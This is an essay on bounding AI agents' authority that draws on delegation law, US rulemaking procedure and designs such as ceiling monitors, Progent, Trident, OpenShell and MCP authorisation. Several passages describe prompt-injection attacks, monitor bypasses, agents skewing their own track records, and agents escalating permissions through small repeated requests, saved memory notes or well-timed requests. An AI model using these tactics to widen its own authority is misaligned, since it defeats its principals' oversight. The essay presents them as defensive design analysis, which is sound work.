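In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the FCC without having to decide whether the agency was right about what would best serve federal policy. "An agency may not confer power upon itself," the Court wrote, because an agency that could expand its power past a limit set by Congress could override Congress. The Court added that if the Communications Act's general goal had conflicted with the clause limiting the FCC's reach, it would have been disinclined to favour the goal. Similarly, an AI agent holding a €6,000 invoice may be right that prompt payment serves the purpose of its mandate, but it still may not pay more than its ceiling allows.

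Under the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate", someone who has been given a power may not pass it on. In an English case of 1815, a woman entrusted a ship's master with a shipment of hats to sell in the West Indies. He could not find buyers, so he handed the hats to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. He may well have been trying to help, but he lost the case because she had placed her confidence in him personally. The rule is only a presumption. A principal can permit subdelegation, custom can imply it, and a delegate may usually pass on mechanical tasks that need little judgement.

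Those tasks have been hard to define in European law. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left a scheme for financing scrap metal supplies to outside bodies, and the company Meroni challenged it. In 1958, the Court of Justice allowed the delegation of "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can check against objective criteria (key passage reproduced in Patrin, 2021). Wide discretion is different because it replaces the delegator's choices with the delegate's and so "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility". The High Authority had an observer with a veto on the boards of those bodies, but this did not save the scheme, as Simoncini (2025) recounts in *Eroding Meroni*.

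The court later relaxed the rule. After the financial crisis, the EU had given its markets regulator, ESMA, an emergency power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own and hope the price will fall. The United Kingdom objected that this gave ESMA too much political discretion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) upheld the power because it was subject to conditions. ESMA may act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities have failed to address adequately. It must consult the EU's systemic risk board, notify national authorities and review each measure at least every three months.

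Simoncini argues that such cases have eroded the Meroni rule, and that its division between technical and political decisions was never sound because technical assessments also involve value judgements. In 2017, the EU's agency for failing banks arranged the sale of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, for one euro, and the Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that the technical and discretionary parts of such a plan were "inextricably linked", and treated the Commission's endorsement as the decision with legal effect. This keeps the Commission formally responsible, but it had little time to exercise that responsibility.

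### The ceiling model

Zhang and Zhang turn the ban on an agent widening its own authority into a rule that software can apply. When the principal issues a grant, she sets a ceiling B, an initial set of active permissions P within it, and a list of changes after which the grant may remain in force. B and P are sets of effects on the outside world, such as a transfer of a certain sum to a certain account. A monitor, a program outside the agent's control, checks every act that could have such an effect.

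The agent, or the software around it, can propose a new set of permissions at any time. If the proposal would add anything to P, it must first satisfy a condition written into the grant, such as approval by a named person. The monitor then applies one formula:

P = proposal ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that P keeps only what is in both sets. Suppose an approved supplier sends a €5,800 invoice for a saw, the agent proposes a limit of €6,000 an invoice, and the accounts manager approves that limit. The monitor cuts it to €5,000. The monitor would also drop a forty-first supplier if the proposal included one, because B contains only the original 40.

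The ceiling stops the agent from paying for the saw, but the agent can now pay every invoice between €2,000 and €5,000, which nobody wanted. A company using this formula should therefore have the monitor compare a proposal with B before anyone approves it. If the ceiling rules out the payment that prompted the request, the accounts manager should reject the request and send the invoice to the finance director.

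### Why the effects stay inside the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that nothing the agent does under the grant can have an effect outside B. The proof for a single grant takes five steps.

1. Every effect that the ceiling is meant to control comes from an act that the monitor has admitted.
2. The monitor admits an act only if all the effects it requests are in P.
3. An admitted act has no effects beyond those it requested.
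4. P is inside B, because the formula removes everything that is not in B.
5. The effects of each act are therefore inside its request, which is inside P, which is inside B. Since B never changes during the grant, this remains true after any number of acts and proposals.

In symbols, Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P ⊆ B, where ⊆ means "is contained in". No step depends on what the agent wants, how capable it is or whether an attacker controls it, so the whole chain depends on the monitor.

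Step 1 fails if the agent can act without going through the monitor. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) finds this weakness in much current software. In Microsoft's governance toolkit for agents, for example, the component that applies the rules runs in the same process as the agents it governs. Many other safeguards inspect the instructions an agent gives a tool but can't control other programs that the tool starts. The proof also fails if the agent can rewrite the monitor or the monitor's records, so any change to the monitor has to come from someone with more authority than the agent.

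Step 3 is harder to guarantee because tools change. Suppose an update makes the payment tool send a copy of every transfer, including the supplier's bank details, to an outside analytics service. If the monitor has no record of the update, it will still treat each request as a single transfer inside P and admit it. Every payment will then leak data, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly. Zhang and Zhang construct a similar case with a program for testing code, and show that the number of effects outside the ceiling can grow without limit.

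An agent with several mandates also needs a rule that each act must be valid under a single mandate. Otherwise, an agent that may pay suppliers up to €5,000 and refund customers up to €10,000 could combine the payee from the first mandate with the limit from the second and send a supplier €8,000.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that an act serves the principal's purpose. For example, a payment for goods that never arrived can still be inside B. The theorem also covers each effect separately, so it does not restrict the flow of information between effects. If the agent may read one supplier's prices and write to another, it can disclose the prices without any effect outside the ceiling. The formula does not add up payments either, so the monthly limit needs a separate counter.

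### Passing work to a helper

In the ceiling model, a subagent can receive only permissions that the agent that starts it has and that the subtask needs. For example, the furniture maker's agent might start a subagent to compare invoices from three timber suppliers with the delivery records. The subagent could read those invoices and records. It could not send a transfer, because the comparison does not require one, and it could not read the payroll, because the first agent cannot read it either.

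If the subagent starts another, the same rule applies, so permissions can only stay the same or shrink at each step. The containment proof therefore extends to every subagent, provided that the chain back to the original grant is finite. The grant also lists the kinds of subagent that the agent may start. A subagent outside the conditions of the original grant needs a new grant from the principal, much as the ship's master needed the owner's consent to use another seller.

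This rule limits each subagent but not all of them together. In the formal version of the model, a grant can include a budget of, say, 20 payments, and no subagent's budget may exceed its parent's. Ten subagents could therefore each receive a budget of 20 and make 200 payments between them. Each payment would be of a permitted kind, so the theorem would still hold. Only a limit on total payments across the whole mandate would prevent this.

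The Meroni judgment suggests that narrowing a subagent's permissions may not stop responsibility from passing to it. The timber subagent can only read, but if the first agent pays every invoice that the subagent marks as matched, the subagent is deciding what the company owes. To avoid this, the mandate could define a match by objective criteria, such as the same order number, the ordered price and a delivered quantity no smaller than the quantity billed, and have the subagent return everything else. The first agent, or ordinary software, could then check the result. As Banco Popular showed, the facts and the judgement in some decisions can't be separated so easily. If the timber arrived damp and the supplier offers a discount, both should go to a person.

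### Changes that suspend the grant

A grant can become outdated when the agent or its task changes, so the model includes a separate check for such changes. If a change is not on the grant's list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next act, even if P is still inside B. Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping groups, which the furniture maker could treat as follows.

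| What changes | Example | Does the grant survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions or memory | The AI company replaces version 6.1 of the model with 6.2 | Yes, because the list covers minor updates |
| Its tools | The payment tool gains instant transfers, which the bank cannot recall | No, until the finance director has considered them |
| Its subagents | The agent starts a subagent of a listed kind | Yes, with reduced permissions |
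| The stage of the task | The agent moves from preparing a batch of payments to sending it | Yes, but sending requires its own permission |
| The information it trusts | A sentence from a supplier's email becomes a standing rule in its memory | No |
| The controls around it | Someone switches off the payment log | No |

Suppose the AI company replaces version 6.2 with version 7, and the list does not cover new main versions. The monitor suspends the grant, even though the agent's limit is still €2,000 and its suppliers are the same 40, because the finance director's decision was about the earlier version. Version 7 may well be better at the job, but if it is worse, the €2,000 limit will only reduce the damage. She can issue a new grant after testing version 7, and until then the company needs a person who can pay the bills.

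The principal also has to finalize the list when she issues the grant. An agent that could add "new main versions" to the list would be extending its own authority, just as it would by raising its payment limit.

It's difficult to draw up a good list. If any change to the software ends the grant, trivial updates will keep interrupting the work. If only changes to the tools end it, the monitor will miss a new model, a new stage of the task or a weakened control. AI companies can also replace a model without telling users. And two listed changes may be harmless separately but dangerous together. For instance, the agent might add a software component and then edit a setting, and the combination might open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model.

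### Laws that approve changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem, because software that learns from new data is hard to regulate if every improvement needs a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allow a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes when it first applies to sell an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other modifications may still need one.

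The EU's AI Act makes a comparable distinction for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes do not count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and included them in the first assessment's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* says that a change of operating system or software architecture, for example, may require a new assessment, and that a change of intended purpose makes the system a new one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports an agreement to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, so there is little experience of how this will work.

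CERRE, a Brussels research centre, gives an example very similar to the furniture maker's. A vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether the system needs a new assessment depends largely on whether the first one anticipated such a change. Providers can therefore save themselves later work by defining the first assessment broadly. A company selling an agent would have the same incentive if it drafted the list of changes for its customers. The principal should at least approve each item, as the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan.

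Another of CERRE's examples shows that approving a change to one system may not be enough. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk, and two others use its scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. An update to the first system, made under an approved plan, improves its estimates for elderly patients. But the other systems were validated on the old scores, and the alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. The furniture maker would have the same problem if an update to the warehouse system began recording part-deliveries as complete. The furniture maker's list should therefore cover the systems that supply the agent's information.

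The legal schemes also depend on someone having assessed the original system for a defined purpose. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems often have no such baseline, and that an agent's own actions may take it into a high-risk use that nobody chose. A mandate can supply the missing baseline for one company's agent. When considering a new model, the company could run the old and new models on the same 200 old invoices and see where their decisions differ. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, describes a similar approach for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one under the AI Act. That approach would compare the models' abilities or individual answers, or use indirect measures of how much the modification changed the model.

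### Narrowing and widening

A monitor can accept a narrower set of permissions without asking anyone, because the principal has already consented to everything that remains. A wider set contains at least one act that the current permissions do not allow, and the agent's wish to perform it does not count as the principal's consent. A swap also counts as widening. If the agent offers to give up permission to pay 39 suppliers in return for permission to pay one it cannot pay now, it would be able to pay far fewer suppliers, but the principal would still have to approve the new one.

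*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this principle. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. As the work proceeds, the model proposes changes to the rules. A separate program, called a solver, uses logic to determine whether the new rules allow any tool call that the old ones did not. A change that allows no new calls takes effect automatically, and any other change needs approval.

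In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent needs new permissions to read the messages and post the summary, so the system requests approval. Once the agent finds the right Slack name, the system narrows the posting permission to that recipient without requesting approval again. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Even if this instruction misleads the model that writes the rules, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

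Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Without protection, 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. The initial rules alone cut this to 2.5 per cent. With updates switched on, 1.0 per cent succeeded, even though the software automatically approved every widening of the agent's permissions. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each widening. Most of the protection therefore came from starting with narrow permissions. Only 6 per cent of the proposed changes were widenings, so a person would have had few to review. An agent that works for months could still generate many requests.

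A reviewer in an experiment is also likely to be more careful than a clerk with 30 other things to do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve requests for wider permissions that they should refuse. Their system can include fixed rules, written by people, that cap the agent's permissions and that no later update can override. Without these rules, only the approver prevents the agent from gaining more and more permissions.

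Automatic narrowing can stop the agent from doing its job, although it cannot let the agent do more. An attacker who gets the system to flag a genuine supplier as suspicious could block payments to that supplier without anyone's approval. The monitor should therefore notify someone when it narrows a permission, even though it does not need approval to do so.

### What a good record can earn

Many employers give new staff more freedom as they prove reliable, and it seems natural to treat agents the same way. For example, the furniture maker could raise the agent's limit to €3,500 after 100 payments without a recorded error. Zhang and Zhang accept such increases if the new limit is below the ceiling, but they object to schemes in which a good record can raise the ceiling itself.

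The agent can skew its own record. Its mandate requires it to set doubtful invoices aside, so it can soon reach 100 clean payments by setting aside everything difficult. If it also writes the log, an attacker who controls it can make the log look perfect. Even an accurate record of paying 100 small bills for screws and varnish is limited evidence of how the agent would handle a €4,900 bill for machinery.

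Below the ceiling, these weaknesses matter less. If the agent's record is worthless and its limit rises to the €5,000 ceiling, the company faces a risk that the finance director accepted when she issued the mandate. If the record could also raise the ceiling, the risk she accepted would have had no fixed limit. Zhang and Zhang prove more generally that when an agent can produce all the evidence needed to reach a given level of authority, that level is the only limit the system guarantees, however little authority the agent has today. Without a ceiling, even an agent with the lowest level of authority is therefore unlimited for security purposes.

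The company can get a stronger guarantee by making some increases depend on something the agent can't produce, such as a manager's signature or an outside audit. If any limit above €3,500 requires the accounts manager to check 20 payments against the goods in the warehouse, no log entry can raise the agent's limit past that amount. The finance director may also consider the agent's record when deciding whether to issue a new mandate with a higher ceiling. This is consistent with the Louisiana case, in which the FCC could still ask Congress for the power it lacked.

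### Too high to protect, too low to be useful

Zhang and Zhang concede that a high ceiling offers little protection, that a low one interrupts useful work, and that they have no general method for choosing between them. A critic could go further and say that the model just shifts the problem to whoever sets the ceiling, who has to guess the agent's future needs and will probably guess high to avoid complaints.

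The ceiling does not have to match the agent's daily needs, because the active permissions handle ordinary work. The finance director can base it on the largest loss she would tolerate. Suppose that of last year's 240 invoices, 225 were for €2,000 or less, 12 were between €2,000 and €5,000, and three were larger. With a ceiling of €5,000, three invoices a year would go to her. Raising it to €20,000 might spare her those three interruptions. But once the agent's active limit had reached that ceiling, a thief who gained control of the agent could take the month's €30,000 in two payments instead of six, leaving less time for anyone to notice.

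A ceiling can also be generous for some actions and strict for others. The agent could be allowed to read every order the company has ever placed, but never to change a bank account. Zou and colleagues argue that people can grant wider permissions when the agent cannot bypass the boundary, because they no longer have to rely on the agent's good behaviour. That seems plausible, but they are arguing for their own design and offer no evidence that companies with firmer boundaries grant wider permissions.

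How easily the principal can issue a new grant matters as much as the amount of the ceiling. If the finance director can raise the ceiling with one click during a busy afternoon, it will be little firmer than the active limit. If a new grant takes three weeks, somebody in accounts will lend the agent a password. The finance director could reasonably aim to issue new grants in a day or two, and pay urgent bills herself in the meantime.

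The objection is strongest where nobody can list an agent's possible effects in advance. The furniture maker can limit the amounts and recipients of supplier payments, but there is no close equivalent for a programming agent that can run any command, because it can do almost anything its computer can. No program can work out in general everything such an agent might cause, so a monitor has to assume the worst and will sometimes block harmless work. The principal can still limit which computer the agent uses, which data it can reach and which outside services it can contact, but within those limits she will have to accept much more uncertainty than the furniture maker does.

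## Deciding on an agent's request for wider permissions

The furniture maker's agent has an active limit of €2,000 an invoice and a ceiling of €5,000, and somebody has to decide whether to raise the limit within that ceiling. The request is usually routine. For example, the regular timber order now costs €2,052, and the agent proposes a limit of €2,200. The accounts manager, whom the mandate names as approver, could agree in five seconds. She would probably be right, but approving requests that quickly would also let bad ones through. US law requires a public agency to complete several steps before it adopts a new rule, and some of those steps would help her.

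### How an American rule is made

Most federal rules go through a procedure called notice and comment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes it in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The steps, including the White House's review of important rules, are roughly as follows.

1. The agency drafts a rule. If the rule is "significant", a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, checks the draft against the law, the president's priorities and the plans of other agencies. For a rule with large economic effects, the agency must also estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives.
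2. The agency publishes a notice that identifies its legal authority and gives the terms of the rule, or at least the subjects it covers.
3. Anyone may send comments.
4. The agency considers them, changes the draft where they persuade it, and explains the result. A significant rule then goes back to the White House.
5. The agency publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect after at least 30 days. For a major rule the wait is 60 days, during which Congress can reject it.

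Because the agency must cite a legal authority, it has to identify its power to make the rule before it argues that the rule is a good idea. Comments supply facts that the agency lacks, and the duty to answer them stops it from collecting them for show. The White House office sees the work of many agencies, so it can notice when two rules conflict. The final delay gives people time to prepare, and to object before the effects become hard to undo.

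White House review is the only close look most rules ever get. Nou (2013), who once worked in the office that does it, reports in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* that the office reviews about 500 to 700 actions a year. Courts review far fewer. Only seven of the more than 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency had made on hazardous air pollutants had led to a court judgment.

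White House review is also the least visible step. An executive order limits the review to ninety days, with a possible extension. But in an example from the legal scholars Farber and O'Connell, it affected the outcome more than the formal notice did. Heinzerling, in *A Pen, a Phone, and the US Code*, objects that the reviewing office delays some rules and in effect vetoes others, mostly in secret. A company that copies the procedure should therefore keep a record of the conversation in which someone makes the decision, as well as the form that person signs afterwards.

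The furniture maker can do this without publishing a formal notice. The agent's proposal would cite the clause that lets the company raise the limit, state the new figure, list the invoices that prompted the request and mention the alternative of paying them by hand. The accounts manager would then give the purchasing department and the warehouse a day to comment. Purchasing might know things the agent can't be expected to know, such as that the timber price will fall again in May or that this supplier has twice billed for the same delivery.

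### One payment or a new limit

The accounts manager can let the agent pay this timber invoice and leave the limit alone, or she can raise the limit. Wrongly approving the invoice costs the company €2,052, while wrongly raising the limit affects every later invoice until the mandate ends or someone notices the mistake. Yet approval screens such as Claude Code's offer one-time and lasting approval side by side.

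*Trident* (2026) describes a system that separates them much more firmly. It is for agents that must read emails and web pages which an attacker may have written. An administrator first writes a root policy that, like the furniture maker's ceiling, neither the agent nor its user can change. A language model then writes narrower rules for the task, based on the user's request. If the agent proposes a call that the root policy allows but the task rules do not, the software normally shows the user the exact call and marks any details that came from an untrusted source. Approval lets that call through once, and the software asks again if the agent proposes the same call later.

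The user must make a separate request to change the rules. The model that drafts the amendment receives the user's words, the original task and the existing rules, but nothing that the agent has read or proposed. A checking program compares the draft with the root policy, the user confirms the checked text, and the amendment expires when the task ends. In the paper's example, an agent pays a caterer's invoice, and the caterer then adds a small fee for damage. The task rules allow only one payment. The user may approve just this fee or ask for a rule that allows further payments to this caterer. A request to pay a new bank account named in an email never reaches the user, because the root policy forbids it.

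The drafting model works without the agent's proposals because anyone who can steer the agent could otherwise steer the rules as well. This is stricter than the system of Shi and colleagues, whose model updates the rules as results come in. But the stricter design requires the user to notice that a new rule would help and put it into words. It is unclear how well people do this, and the researchers granted every approval request when they compared *Trident* with other systems.

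*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) supports the same separation with the general principle that a right to answer an agent's prompts must not include a right to edit its rules. An automated approver can also treat lasting changes differently from single acts. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents such an approver in the company's programming agent, lists "broad or persistent security weakening" among the actions the approver is designed to block.

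Single approvals can still add up to a rule, as the consecutive ten-day suspensions did in *SEC v. Sloan*. If the timber order comes to €2,052 every month, the accounts manager will keep approving the same exception, and by the third time she will probably have stopped reading the request. The software could count such approvals and, after two or three of the same kind, ask her to decide explicitly whether to change the limit.

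### From a refusal to a new rule in OpenShell

OpenShell, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs an agent in a sandbox and controls which programs and network addresses it can use. These controls sit outside the agent's process, where the agent cannot override them. A feature called policy advisor, which is off by default, lets the agent ask for a change to the controls after it is refused access. *Use Policy Advisor*, NVIDIA's documentation as of May 2026, describes how this works from start to finish.

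Suppose the agent tries to update a help page stored on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenShell blocks the request and replies with the program, the address, the kind of request and the missing rule. The agent reads its current policy and submits a proposal in a fixed format. A good proposal covers one kind of request on the smallest workable part of the site, such as writing to the folder that holds the help pages. The proposal waits outside the sandbox until a developer approves or rejects it. A developer who rejects it can give a reason, such as that the rule should cover only that folder, and the agent can submit a narrower version. After an approval, OpenShell loads the new rule into the running sandbox, and the agent can retry the original request once. The log records the refusal, the proposal, the decision, the reload and the successful retry.

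The best feature of this design is that the developer approves a structured rule. NVIDIA calls this rule "the approval contract" and treats the agent's explanation only as supporting context, so a persuasive explanation can't make the permission wider than the rule's text. Internal network addresses also stay blocked, whatever the agent requests, until a developer adds them separately.

But only the developer has to see the proposal, and the example rule in the documentation has no end date. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026), which covers a package for running always-on assistants in OpenShell, approved addresses survive a restart and disappear only when someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. An assistant meant to run indefinitely may keep the same sandbox for a long time.

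A draft change to OpenShell's code would let software make some of these decisions. zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, a proposal that a developer on the project posted in May, adds a program called a prover, which compares the policy before and after the requested change. It asks four questions:

- Could the agent reach the special network addresses from which cloud machines obtain credentials?
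- Could a program whose traffic OpenShell cannot inspect reach a service for which the agent holds a credential?
- Could a program use a credential with a service that it could not reach before?
- Could a program do something new, such as write as well as read, on a service where it already uses a credential?

If the answer to any of the four questions is yes, a person has to decide. If all four answers are no and the operator has switched on automatic approval, the software approves the change in about a second. Without automatic approval, people decide every request. In the demonstration, the agent's request to read a public file was approved automatically, while its request to write a file with a credential had to wait for a person. NVIDIA's documentation from the same month describes only the manual route, so the four questions are better evidence of what a designer would ask than of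 how companies use OpenShell.

The four questions are sensible for protecting credentials, but none concerns the information the agent could send out. A request for access to a new public website that needs no credential would pass all four, even if the agent had just read the company's price list. A principal therefore has to choose questions that suit the mandate. The furniture maker might ask whether a change lets money reach a new recipient, allows a new kind of act, lets the agent edit a record that others use to check it, or gives it two powers that the company normally separates. Raising the limit to €2,200 does none of these. Letting the agent correct delivery records does at least two, much as access to the stock records did at the wholesaler, even though it leaves the limit unchanged.

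### Step-up authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, describes how an agent can get more permission while it works. If the agent's token does not cover a request, the service should refuse the request and list the scopes required. The software running the agent then asks the authorisation server for a new token, the user consents if the server requires it, and the software retries the request, at most a few times.

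The advantage of this over OpenShell's method is that the service specifies what the request needs, so the agent does not have to work it out. The service should also list all the missing scopes at once, so the user isn't prompted several times for one action. But a scope for writing files covers everything the service has put under it, which may be far more than a folder of help pages.

The bigger difference is that permissions accumulate. When the software asks for a new token, it combines the newly required scopes with all those it requested earlier. Without this, an agent that gained permission to write files might lose its permission to read the calendar. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the protocol, says the clarification helps long tasks that need more privileges along the way. Under a standing mandate, however, an agent that needed to write to the delivery records once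 in March would still be asking for that scope in September. On a literal reading, the software would even ask again for a scope that the user had turned down.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) also points out that MCP gives a service no standard way to check whether the user is still there. For example, a user connects an agent to a database and grants it an administrator's scope. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes the database, and the call goes ahead because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. WorkOS recommends a separate, single-use approval for such acts, tied to the user, the exact operation and a recent login. WorkOS sells login software, so the advice suits its business, but the same approval screen would also work for the furniture maker's one-off payments.

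### How much a human approver adds

Most of these designs leave the hardest decisions to a person reading a request on a screen. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that this offers limited protection. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and approved its commands. Once per session, the text of an approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while the classifier in Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

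Adding human review to the classifier stopped few additional dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that testers approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. Together they stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands the classifier missed, well below their rate for dangerous commands in general, so those commands seem to have been hard for people to recognise too.

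Anthropic had the same commercial interest in this result as in its figures on users' settings. The testers may have been careless because none of their own work was at stake, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, only a very large bias would explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

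The same people may be more attentive to other kinds of request. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. A plan comes before the work starts, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants done. The fortieth permission prompt shows a line of code and delays a job the user wants finished. Part of the difference must have other causes, since people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. The 39 per cent rate shows that users read plans, but not that they recognise the risky ones.

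This is a reason to make requests for wider permissions look as much like plans as possible. The accounts manager should see few of them, and each should state its consequence in words she uses: "From tomorrow, the agent may pay any of the 40 suppliers up to €2,200 an invoice without asking you." Anthropic's testers judged single commands, so we still need to test whether people decide any better on proposals written like this.

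### Ways around the procedure

A procedure controls only the changes that go through it. American agencies may skip advance notice of a rule if they find "good cause", meaning that notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies published no advance notice for about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules between 2003 and 2010. In GAO's sample, agencies cited good cause for 77 per cent of the major rules published without notice.

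The newer GAO report counts 128 major rules without notice among the 1,177 that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025, or about 11 per cent. That share is about two-thirds lower than in the earlier report, but the newer count includes only two types of rule, so the practice may not have fallen that much. The figures also do not measure evasion, because some statutes require an agency to act without notice, 55 of the 128 rules responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, and GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons were good. They do show that an exception for special cases can cover a large part of an agency's work.

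Agencies often issue an urgent rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once, and invite comments later. In the earlier study, they asked for comments on 77 major rules that had skipped notice, but neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule for 26 of them. One of the 26 had drawn 4,627 comments. In the later study, agencies asked for comments on nearly all of the 116 interim rules, but 64 of those rules were never followed by another final rule. Some, such as those for pandemic loans, may not have needed one. Even so, a company that grants an agent an urgent permission should assume that nobody will review it later, and should set an end date when granting it.

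Agencies can also make review harder without avoiding it. Nou describes four ways to do this: an agency can put its policy in a different form, vary the quality of its cost-benefit analysis, choose when to act, or gather allies who would make a reversal difficult. Form matters because the White House reviews guidance documents much less systematically than rules, as Jotwell's review of her article notes. Nou offers a theory with illustrations and hypotheses for others to test, so her article is better evidence that agencies can do these things than that they often do.

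An AI agent could produce similar effects without planning to avoid scrutiny. It might save a note in its memory that deliveries from one supplier "always match", which changes what it pays without anyone reviewing a proposal. It might attach 30 pages of analysis to a request for €200, or send the request at ten to six on the last day of the month because that is when the unpaid invoice becomes urgent. The best defence against the saved note is to treat anything that would let the agent do what it could not do before as a proposal that needs approval, whether it is a rule, a setting or a note.

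Mendelson and Wiener (2014) discuss how courts could discourage agencies from avoiding White House review, for example by considering, when judging a rule, whether that review was complete. A company could similarly examine more closely any permission that an agent received without full review.

An agent can also get around an approval threshold by asking for several small increases instead of one large one. Suppose the finance director lets the accounts manager approve increases of less than 25 per cent in the agent's invoice limit, and decides on larger ones herself. Over the following months the agent makes five requests, each for a rise of 20 per cent.

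| Request | New limit | Rise from the previous limit | Rise from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,400 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | €2,880 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | €3,456 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | €4,147 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | €4,977 | 20% | 149% |

Each request is minor compared with the previous limit, so the accounts manager can approve all five. The limit is then almost two and a half times the original and €23 below the ceiling, although the finance director has made no decisions since she issued the mandate. Nobody has broken a rule, and every request may have been prompted by a real invoice.

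Measuring each increase from the baseline, which is the mandate as first issued or last renewed in full, prevents small increases from adding up without the finance director's review. The accounts manager can then approve a total limit of up to €2,500, and the second request has to go to the finance director. The software must keep the baseline figure and compare every request with it. If an approval or a new accounts manager could reset the baseline, small increases could add up again. A percentage doesn't measure changes in the kind of permission, such as permission to edit delivery records, so those requests should go to the finance director whatever the amount.

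### Delay, and a lighter procedure for lighter requests

One objection is that all this takes too long. Nou cites figures showing that agencies took an average of 844 days under President Clinton and 813 under President George W. Bush to complete a rule after it first appeared on their agendas. The shorter average is more than four times the length of the furniture maker's entire mandate. In 1992, the legal scholar Thomas McGarity helped popularise the term "ossification" for the fear that courts and presidents had added so many requirements that agencies could hardly make rules.

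The evidence for ossification is weaker than commonly thought. Long average times for making a rule do not show how much of that time procedure takes up, since agencies also need time for research. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied four decades of Interior Department rules and concluded in 2012 that the signs of a serious or widespread problem were mixed and fairly weak. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's 1990 case study of car safety is more worrying. It found that the federal car safety agency, after losses in court, had largely turned from writing new standards to ordering recalls of defective cars, for which the procedure was easier.

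*Presidential Influence Over Agency Rulemaking* (Ketcham-Colwill, 2014) calls for enforceable time limits on White House review and more openness about what happens during it. The furniture maker could likewise give each approver a deadline. A missed deadline should send the request to the finance director and never count as approval, since an agent could otherwise gain permissions whenever approvers were busy.

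The better reply to the objection is that only a few requests need the full procedure. American law lets an agency handle routine matters with a lighter one, the "direct final rule", which takes effect on a stated date unless someone sends an adverse comment during the comment period. If someone does, the agency has to withdraw the rule, and it may start again with the ordinary procedure. GAO found 12 major rules of this type in its later study, and the agencies withdrew none of them. Either the agencies had chosen uncontroversial subjects or too few people were watching, but 12 rules are too few to tell which.

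The furniture maker might use these tiers:

| Request | Example | Who decides, and how | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act within the ceiling | Pay a timber invoice for €2,052 | The accounts manager, who sees the exact payment and the delivery record | That payment only |
| Small change, up to 25% above the baseline | Raise the limit to €2,200 | The accounts manager, after purchasing and the warehouse have had one working day to object; an objection sends it to the finance director | Until the mandate ends |
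| Larger change within the ceiling, or a new kind of act | Raise the limit to €2,880 | The finance director, with comments and a written reason | Until the mandate ends, or an earlier date |
| Emergency within the ceiling | Replace flooded stock at up to €3,500 an invoice | The accounts manager, who tells the finance director the same day | Seven days, once per mandate |
| Anything above the ceiling | Pay €5,800 for a saw | The finance director, who pays it herself or issues a new mandate | As she decides |

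Most requests would fall in the top two rows and take between a minute and a day. Objections to small changes are handled as they are under a direct final rule, but silence from purchasing only means that purchasing does not object. The accounts manager still has to approve the change.

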